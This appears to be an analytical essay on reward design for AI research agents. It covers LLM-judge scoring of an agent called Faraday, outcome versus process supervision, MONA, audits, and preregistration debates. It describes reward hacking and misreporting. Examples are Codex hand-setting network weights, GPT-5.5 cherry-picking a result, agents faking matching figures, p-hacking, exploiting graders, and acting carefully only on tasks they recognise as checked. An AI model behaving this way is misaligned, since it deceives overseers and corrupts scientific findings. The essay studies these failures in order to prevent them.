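Faraday trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. The judge scored it above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of these tasks, and on 60% of 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. On the new tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Its base model was the weakest of all the agents tested, so the training improved it in ways that carried over to other fields.

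But Faraday had trained to score well with this judge, and human experts agree with the judge only loosely. On ten tasks that Falck and colleagues chose because their judge disagreed with a simpler one, the judge and a human ranked about 60% of pairs of attempts in the same order, while two humans agreed on about 65%. In a second study, experts who didn't know which agent was which ranked Faraday's attempt first in 29 of 41 cases, when chance would give about 14. The researchers had picked attempts where the judge put Faraday far ahead, so the result doesn't show which agent people would prefer on a typical task.

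Faraday has some of the habits that a developer would want a reward for conduct to produce. In one task, after the first attempts to train a network to produce a regular rhythm failed, Codex, working under Faraday, began to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working on its own, steered the network towards the right answer and then picked a version that happened to show it.

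We can't tell whether the marks for conduct or the marks for results produced these habits, because Falck and colleagues did not train a version with only one kind of mark. Faraday's advantage was largest in its use of the computing budget and in supporting the paper's claim. It only matched Claude on following instructions and not cheating.

The marks for results could encourage faking if a paper were wrong. Suppose an agent tests a false claim faithfully and finds nothing. It gets full marks for conduct and none for the result, an average of 0.6. An agent that fakes a matching figure undetected gets 1. If the judge catches the fake and gives 0 for the claim, the experiment and honesty, the agent still gets 0.4 for the matching figure and a well-used budget. Faking therefore scores higher on average unless the judge catches it at least two thirds of the time. If a caught fake earned nothing,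 the judge would need to catch only 40% of them.

Falck and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing well-known papers. They write that a larger collection would need judges that recognize when a claim doesn't replicate and agents that report this honestly.

One of their tests shows how the problem could arise. They altered ten tasks in two ways each, and Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 versions. In half of them, the paper makes a different claim, usually the opposite of the original, and the judge's reference figure supports the new claim. For example, the original paper on Adam, a popular training algorithm, reports that training can become unstable without a certain correction, and the altered paper claims that the correction is unnecessary. If the original is right, a thorough experiment should contradict the altered paper, so a high mark for supporting its claim might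 be a bad sign. Falck and colleagues caution that they never checked the judge against humans on altered tasks.

### Judging steps by foresight or hindsight

Outcome supervision rewards an agent for how its work turns out, while process supervision rewards it for the individual steps. Faraday's training falls between the two. The judge scores the whole project and estimates how much each step contributed. The training algorithm then adjusts the model more strongly for the steps that mattered most. When Falck and colleagues gave every step equal weight, starting from a late stage of training, the average reward collapsed after about 50 updates. A single score for an hour of work seems to have been too crude for the agent to learn from reliably.

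This is evidence for scoring steps, but not for ignoring results, since the judge had seen how the project ended. Falck and colleagues suggest that judging in hindsight may reduce reward hacking, because a scoring procedure fixed in advance is easier for an agent to learn to exploit. They say this remains to be seen. Goel and colleagues' agent learned to exploit its language-model grader, which is a reason to doubt that judging in hindsight would help.

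Farquhar and colleagues' MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") takes the opposite approach, because its overseer scores each step only by how well they expect it to turn out. An agent can't gain by setting up a trick that will work later unless the overseer approves of the trick.

In the programming experiment, part of the reward that the agent lost under MONA had come from gaming, so the drop in reward overstates the real loss in performance. The real loss is the good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize, and in research it could be large. If the overseer's marks correlate at only 0.3 with the true value of ideas, the agent learns to produce ideas that mostly just suit the overseer's taste.

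An overseer can get better at judging ideas by studying finished experiments. If the correlation between its ratings and the ideas' actual quality rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the idea it picked from 100 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average instead of 0.75. The agent would benefit from past results even though its reward never depended on the result of its current study.

### Letting some results count

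A developer who wants agents to learn from results without encouraging them to cheat could combine the two kinds of reward, for example by rewarding the results on closed tasks, where someone already knows the right answer, and ignoring them on open ones. Closed tasks can teach an agent not to p-hack. Suppose half of the tasks contain a real effect and half contain none, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for the right answer. An honest agent that runs one test with 90% power is right about 93% of the time. An agent that tries 20 independent analyses finds nearly all the real effects but reports a false one in 64% of the empty tasks, so it is right about 68% of the time.

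This scheme again allows every trick that works on a fixed score, such as finding the hidden answers or exploiting a flaw in the test. An agent may also learn to recognize closed tasks and be careful only on those. If it can influence which tasks count as closed, it will choose the ones it expects to get right. The developer should therefore label the tasks before the agent sees them, and make closed and open tasks look alike.

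Another option is to use results only to train the forecasters who judge how informative a study would be. No agent then gains directly from a positive result, but agents can still collectively distort the forecasts. Suppose each hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true. A well-informed forecaster would value a decisive test of one at 0.29 bits. If agents try 20 analyses on each hypothesis and report whatever is significant, about 66% of the reports are positive. A forecaster trained on these reports would give such hypotheses about a 66% chance of being true and value the next test at 0.93 bits.

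A single human scientist would gain almost nothing by corrupting a shared forecast in this way. But thousands of research agents may run on the same model, so a habit that training reinforces in one will appear in all of them. The developer can reduce the risk by training the forecasters only on studies that separate agents have repeated.

With delayed audits, the developer rewards the agent's plan and conduct straight away, and later examines a random sample of studies more thoroughly. The audit can then use evidence that didn't exist at first, such as a replication. But if the agent loses its reward whenever a finding fails to replicate, the reward depends on results again, and the agent has a reason to avoid unlikely hypotheses. Suppose an honest agent tests hypotheses that have a 50% chance of being true, with 90% power and the usual 5% significance threshold. About 5% of its positive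 results will be false. For an equally honest agent whose hypotheses have a 5% chance of being true, about 51% will be.

Such audits would also miss the lazy agent. A replication easily exposes a false positive, but a null result from an undersized study will usually look fine because a replication may also find nothing. Auditors should check the logs when a replication fails, check the power of null studies just as often, and cancel the reward only if the agent did something wrong. They must also act quickly, because if an audit takes six months, the developer may already have trained the next model on the cheating agent's work.

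## Exploratory research, where a fixed plan fits poorly

Results-blind review suits an agent that can state its hypothesis before it starts, but a lot of research doesn't begin with a hypothesis. Suppose a laboratory that trains language models gives its agents three jobs. One agent tests whether removing duplicates from the training data raises accuracy by at least a point. Another looks through old training runs to find out why some suddenly collapsed. The third has to get a model's loss as low as possible in 25 minutes of training.

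| Kind of work | What the agent has at the start | What it produces | What the developer can fix in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a hypothesis | A question and its possible answers | A verdict | The whole plan |
| Searching for hypotheses | A puzzle or a dataset | Ideas worth testing | The data, the budget and the rules for changing course |
| Optimising a known measure | A measure | A better score | The measure, the final test data and the number of attempts on them |

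Approval in advance works for the duplicates study because a reviewer can consider every outcome before any run starts. In a search, the best next step depends on what the last one showed. Suppose the agent suspects that training collapses above a certain learning rate, and has ten runs to find that threshold. If each run gives a clear answer, a plan that fixes all ten settings in advance can narrow the threshold to one eleventh of the original range. An agent that chooses each setting after seeing the previous result can halve the remaining range with every run, narrowing the threshold to 1/1,024 of the original range.

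The same difficulty arises when researchers are still developing a method. *Ten Points to Improve Reproducibility and Translation of Animal Research* recommends registering animal studies but makes an exception for this case, because researchers will keep changing the procedure until it measures what they want it to.

In optimisation, the result is the goal, so a reward that ignores it would defeat the purpose. An execution reward makes sense here, as long as the score comes from data the agent couldn't use while developing the system. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes that fixing the procedure in advance could reduce leaks from the test data, but notes that a researcher can still preregister a model that optimises a poor measure of real-world success. A good score also shows only that the system does well on that test. If the agent claims that a new normalization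 layer *caused* the improvement, that claim is a hypothesis and needs its own test.

### Whether a fixed plan improves the inference

Some critics doubt that preregistration helps much even with ordinary hypothesis tests. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) reject two arguments for it. The strong one is that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as the rise in false positives when researchers run many tests. Szollosi and colleagues answer that a test's value depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents the theory, so better statistics achieve little if the model represents it poorly. They also consider the weak argument that writing a plan makes researchers think harder, but see little reason to expect this to lead to better theories.

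The blog post *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends preregistration as harm reduction. This seems a fair reply to the strong claim that preregistration is redundant, because sticking to one planned analysis prevents extra false positives whether the theory behind it is good or bad. Lakens (2025) quotes a verdict in his lecture slides that most criticism of preregistration is "half-baked" and has already been answered, and he points out that some critics object for opposite reasons. But some evidence supports the critics, since preregistered psychology studies without a promise of publication had about as many positive results as other studies.

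A more technical objection concerns the rule that researchers may not use the same data twice. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, show that this rule does not hold in general. The ordinary t-test uses the same data to calculate the average and to estimate the noise, and it is valid because statisticians worked out how the resulting statistic behaves. If the data also influence which hypothesis the researcher tests, the calculation may have to allow for that choice. Devezer and colleagues conclude that preregistration can't be a prerequisite for valid inference.

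For example, an agent that runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best one can keep its false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.0026 instead of 0.05:

1 − (1 − 0.0026)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

To judge a result found after 20 analyses, a reader has to know that there were 20, and human researchers seldom record everything they tried. A developer can log the analyses an agent runs, but can't calculate the false-positive rate from them without a formula for how a language model decides what to try next. The developer could instead estimate the rate by shuffling the data's labels, so that there is nothing to find, and running the agent on a hundred shuffled copies. If the agent reports a discovery in 64 of them, its discovery in the real data means very little. This test would be expensive, and it works only if the agent doesn't notice the shuffling.

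Williams, in *Preregistration and Incentives*, uses an economic model in which a researcher wants to publish and an evaluator accepts the report only if it follows the registered plan and is informative enough. If both start with the same knowledge, the plan generally doesn't help. The researcher doesn't need to promise full disclosure, because the evaluator will become suspicious if an expected result is missing. In the model, the researcher is tempted to depart from the plan only when this also benefits the evaluator. A binding plan can therefore prevent both from learning something, such as what a better experiment would have shown.

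In the model, preregistration helps when the researcher knows more than the evaluator. Suppose an experiment records many outcomes, and the researcher has good private reasons to think one of them will respond to the treatment. Naming that outcome beforehand is more credible than naming it afterwards.

The negative half of this result depends on an evaluator who notices what is missing. Real reviewers often don't, as the undeclared changes in clinical trials show. A grader with an agent's full logs is closer to the model's evaluator, so a complete record could partly replace a fixed plan. But if the agent has learned something from pilot runs that the grader hasn't seen, the grader can still learn from the agent's commitment to a hypothesis.

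### Testing before there is anything to test

Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, support stricter testing but think it has exposed a deeper problem, which is that psychologists often don't know enough about their subject to specify a good test. When a plan requires an expected effect size, even highly motivated researchers tend to enter a conventional "medium" effect or their software's default.

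A sound test of a theory needs what the philosopher-psychologist Paul Meehl called a derivation chain, which links the theory to the numbers in the experiment. The chain includes clear concepts, valid measures, a causal account of how the concepts are related, the conditions in which the theory should hold, and assumptions from outside the theory. For example, to test whether social exclusion makes people more sensitive to pain, researchers have to assume that their procedure makes participants feel excluded and doesn't affect pain in some other way. If the study finds no effect, the theory may still be right, because another part of the chain could be wrong.

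Nosek, Beck and colleagues had already conceded in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* that planning analyses in advance takes practice. Scheel and colleagues doubt that inexperience is the main difficulty. They want researchers to spend more time on description, measurement and finding out where an effect appears and disappears, and they want this work rewarded in its own right.

This criticism applies to much of the work that research agents do. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) observes that large parts of language-processing research have effects without theories to explain them, and that one could reasonably argue for developing theories first. An agent makes this problem harder to see because it will readily give an expected effect size even without any basis for one. If only hypothesis tests are rewarded, it will also produce a hypothesis for every project.

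Some of those hypotheses will be confirmed by luck. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) warns that registration can give undeserved credit to a successful guess that no theory supported. It adds that researchers may become so attached to a registered method that they don't consider criticism of it or explore data that could teach them more.

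### Journal formats for exploration

*Cortex* launched a separate format for exploratory work in 2017. In *Exploratory Reports*, McIntosh (2017) explains that the journal had found registered reports best suited to replications and mature questions, where earlier studies allow precise predictions. He worried that if registered studies became the most respected kind, researchers would have even more reason to disguise exploratory work as hypothesis testing.

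Reviewers of an Exploratory Report judge the question, the rigour of the methods, the value of the data and the quality of the theory. Authors must upload their data when they submit. McIntosh considers conventional significance tests arguably meaningless in this kind of work and welcomes papers with no p-values. He asks for stronger evidence than usual if authors draw a firm conclusion, because any large dataset contains shallow patterns. The format is not meant to rescue weak experiments.

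Cortex's *Exploratory Reports Guidelines* (2021) widened the format to include the groundwork that Scheel and colleagues recommend. Researchers can submit definitions of key concepts, studies of a measure's reliability, or tests of the assumptions behind a method. The guidelines generally require estimates of effect sizes and encourage authors to show how their results change under different reasonable analyses.

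The format removes the need to invent a prediction, but it isn't results-blind, so reviewers see the findings and can still prefer an exciting pattern to a dull one. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many researchers use it. Chambers and McIntosh (2020) counted 23 registered reports in *Cortex* about seven years after the journal introduced them, so even the journal's better-known format had produced few papers.

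Dirnagl (2020) argues in *Preregistration of exploratory research* that preregistration needs only slight changes to suit discovery research. McIntosh thinks an exploratory study could be registered, but that doing so might be so complex that it would defeat its purpose. How practical it is depends largely on whether researchers have to register every step or only the rules for choosing the next one.

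### Fixing the rules for adapting

The study contracts in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* set rules for how the agent chooses its runs. In the learning-rate search, the agent can't list its ten settings in advance, but it can commit to testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time and stopping after ten runs. Anyone with the logs can check that it did. More generally, the contract states which decisions may depend on earlier results, which settings the agent may search, when it must stop, how the number of expected runs may grow or shrink, and which changes need fresh approval.

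An agent that finds something interesting outside these limits can request an amendment or start a separate exploratory branch, whose claims have a lower status. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of software that finds relevant code for language models, labels its own experiments in a similar way. It calls an experiment "pre-registered" only if the design entered the repository's history before any of its data existed. It calls an experiment "design-committed" if the design and the first result date from the same day and only the run logs show which came first. A later preregistered replication counts as preregistered, but it doesn't raise the status of the original estimate.

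Contracts of this kind partly answer an objection in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, which holds that a registration helps only when it is a fixed test procedure that researchers can't adjust. A precise rule for adapting the plan is a fixed procedure, unlike "follow promising directions". But a precise rule can still be bad. For example, "add analyses until one is significant" leaves nothing to the agent's discretion but will eventually produce a false positive. The grader should therefore try a rule on artificial data before approving it for a hypothesis test, as it would an ordinary plan.

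Most of this has not been built yet. Waks and Glocker have working software that controls which runs may start or be retried, but it applies only to experiments whose operators opt in, and they report only one integration test, which used a stand-in approval. They have specified but not implemented early stopping, handling results that arrive at different times, and working across several computing systems. The software that turns plans into runs can't yet process a revised plan. The step that promotes a claim to a higher status is a prototype that can't reliably block unsupported claims in ordinary use. So the software probably couldn't yet enforce even the halving rule.

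### Screening 200 ideas

Exploration produces many false leads, but a second test can remove most of them. Suppose 10% of an agent's 200 ideas are true, and it screens them all with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It then retests every lead on fresh data with the same power and error rate.

| | True ideas | False ideas | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 180 | 90% |
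| After screening | 16 | 9 | 36% |
| After one fresh test of each lead | 12.8 | 0.45 | 3% |

The share of false findings falls so far because 64% of the leads entering the second test are true, compared with 10% of the original ideas.

The second step takes only 25 more tests, though the two steps together lose about seven of the 20 true ideas. A single screening strict enough to let through only 0.45 false ideas would lose more. With the original amount of data, the agent would need a threshold of 0.0025, which would cut the test's power to about 41% and leave eight true ideas instead of nearly 13.

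The second test has to use new data. If the agent repeats the same analysis on the same data, all 25 leads will pass again and 36% of them will still be false. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of how neural networks represent fluids, enforced this with software that kept the test sets for the later experiments sealed unless the relevant preregistration was in the repository and unmodified. The researchers opened each set only once. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a social science system with similar barriers. Its human lead has to choose the question before seeing any estimates and approve the method before seeing the final ones.

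Careless screening raises the number of follow-up tests in the second step from 25 to about 135. If the agent tries up to 20 independent analyses on each idea, it will find all 20 true ideas along with about 115 false ones. One fresh test of each lead, with a single planned analysis, leaves 16 true ideas and nearly six false ones, so about 27% are false. Another fresh test brings this down to 2%. Loose exploration is therefore tolerable if nobody treats the leads as findings and the extra tests are actually run.

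Fresh data don't help with errors that both tests share. Devezer and colleagues give an example in which noisy measurement makes studies almost always miss a large effect. False positives can recur too. If three of the nine false leads come from a bug in the scoring code, they will pass every test that uses that code, and about 20% of the confirmed ideas will be false instead of 3%. A different agent should write the code for the second test.

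### Paying for the search

Rewarding an agent for each lead encourages it to produce many leads. In the example, trying 20 analyses on each idea would raise the agent's reward from 25 to about 135. Rewarding only leads that survive a fresh test is better, but the careless agent would still earn about 22, compared with 13 for the careful agent. This advantage would disappear if each follow-up test reduced the agent's total by at least 8% of the reward for a confirmed lead. However, the reward would still depend on results, so the agent would have a reason to look only where success was likely.

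The developer could instead reward the exploring agent only for its search, regardless of the leads it finds. A grader would approve the rules of the search beforehand and check afterwards that the agent followed them, recorded every analysis, and left data, code and measures that others can use. A different agent would then test the leads and be rewarded as in an ordinary study, whatever the result.

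An agent rewarded this way can search lazily, report nothing and still be rewarded. The developer can check for this by planting effects with known answers. Suppose the developer has put real effects into the data for ten of the ideas, each large enough for the planned screening to detect with 80% power. A careful search should find about eight of them, and an agent that skipped half the ideas would find about four. Rewarding the agent for finding planted effects, with a deduction for reporting effects where the developer has made sure there are none, doesn't bias it towards any particular answer to the open questions. The check works only if the agent can't recognize which effects were planted.

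Keeping the explorer and the tester separate also prevents a conflict of interest when the developer rewards tests by expected information gain. A decisive test of an untried idea with a 10% chance of being true has an expected gain of 0.47 bits, and a test of a lead with a 64% chance has 0.94. The developer is right to reward the test of the lead twice as much, but an explorer that also tested its own leads would then gain from making its ideas look promising.

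The developer should decide whether a project is exploratory or confirmatory before it starts. Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, warn that some publishing formats let researchers keep the flexibility of exploration while presenting their work as confirmatory. An agent could also do the reverse, breaking its plan for a hypothesis test and then relabeling the test as exploration. This could earn it the reward for a well-documented search while it escapes the penalty for an undisclosed change. When a project switches to exploration, the developer should therefore keep the original plan on record, along with the agent's score for following it.
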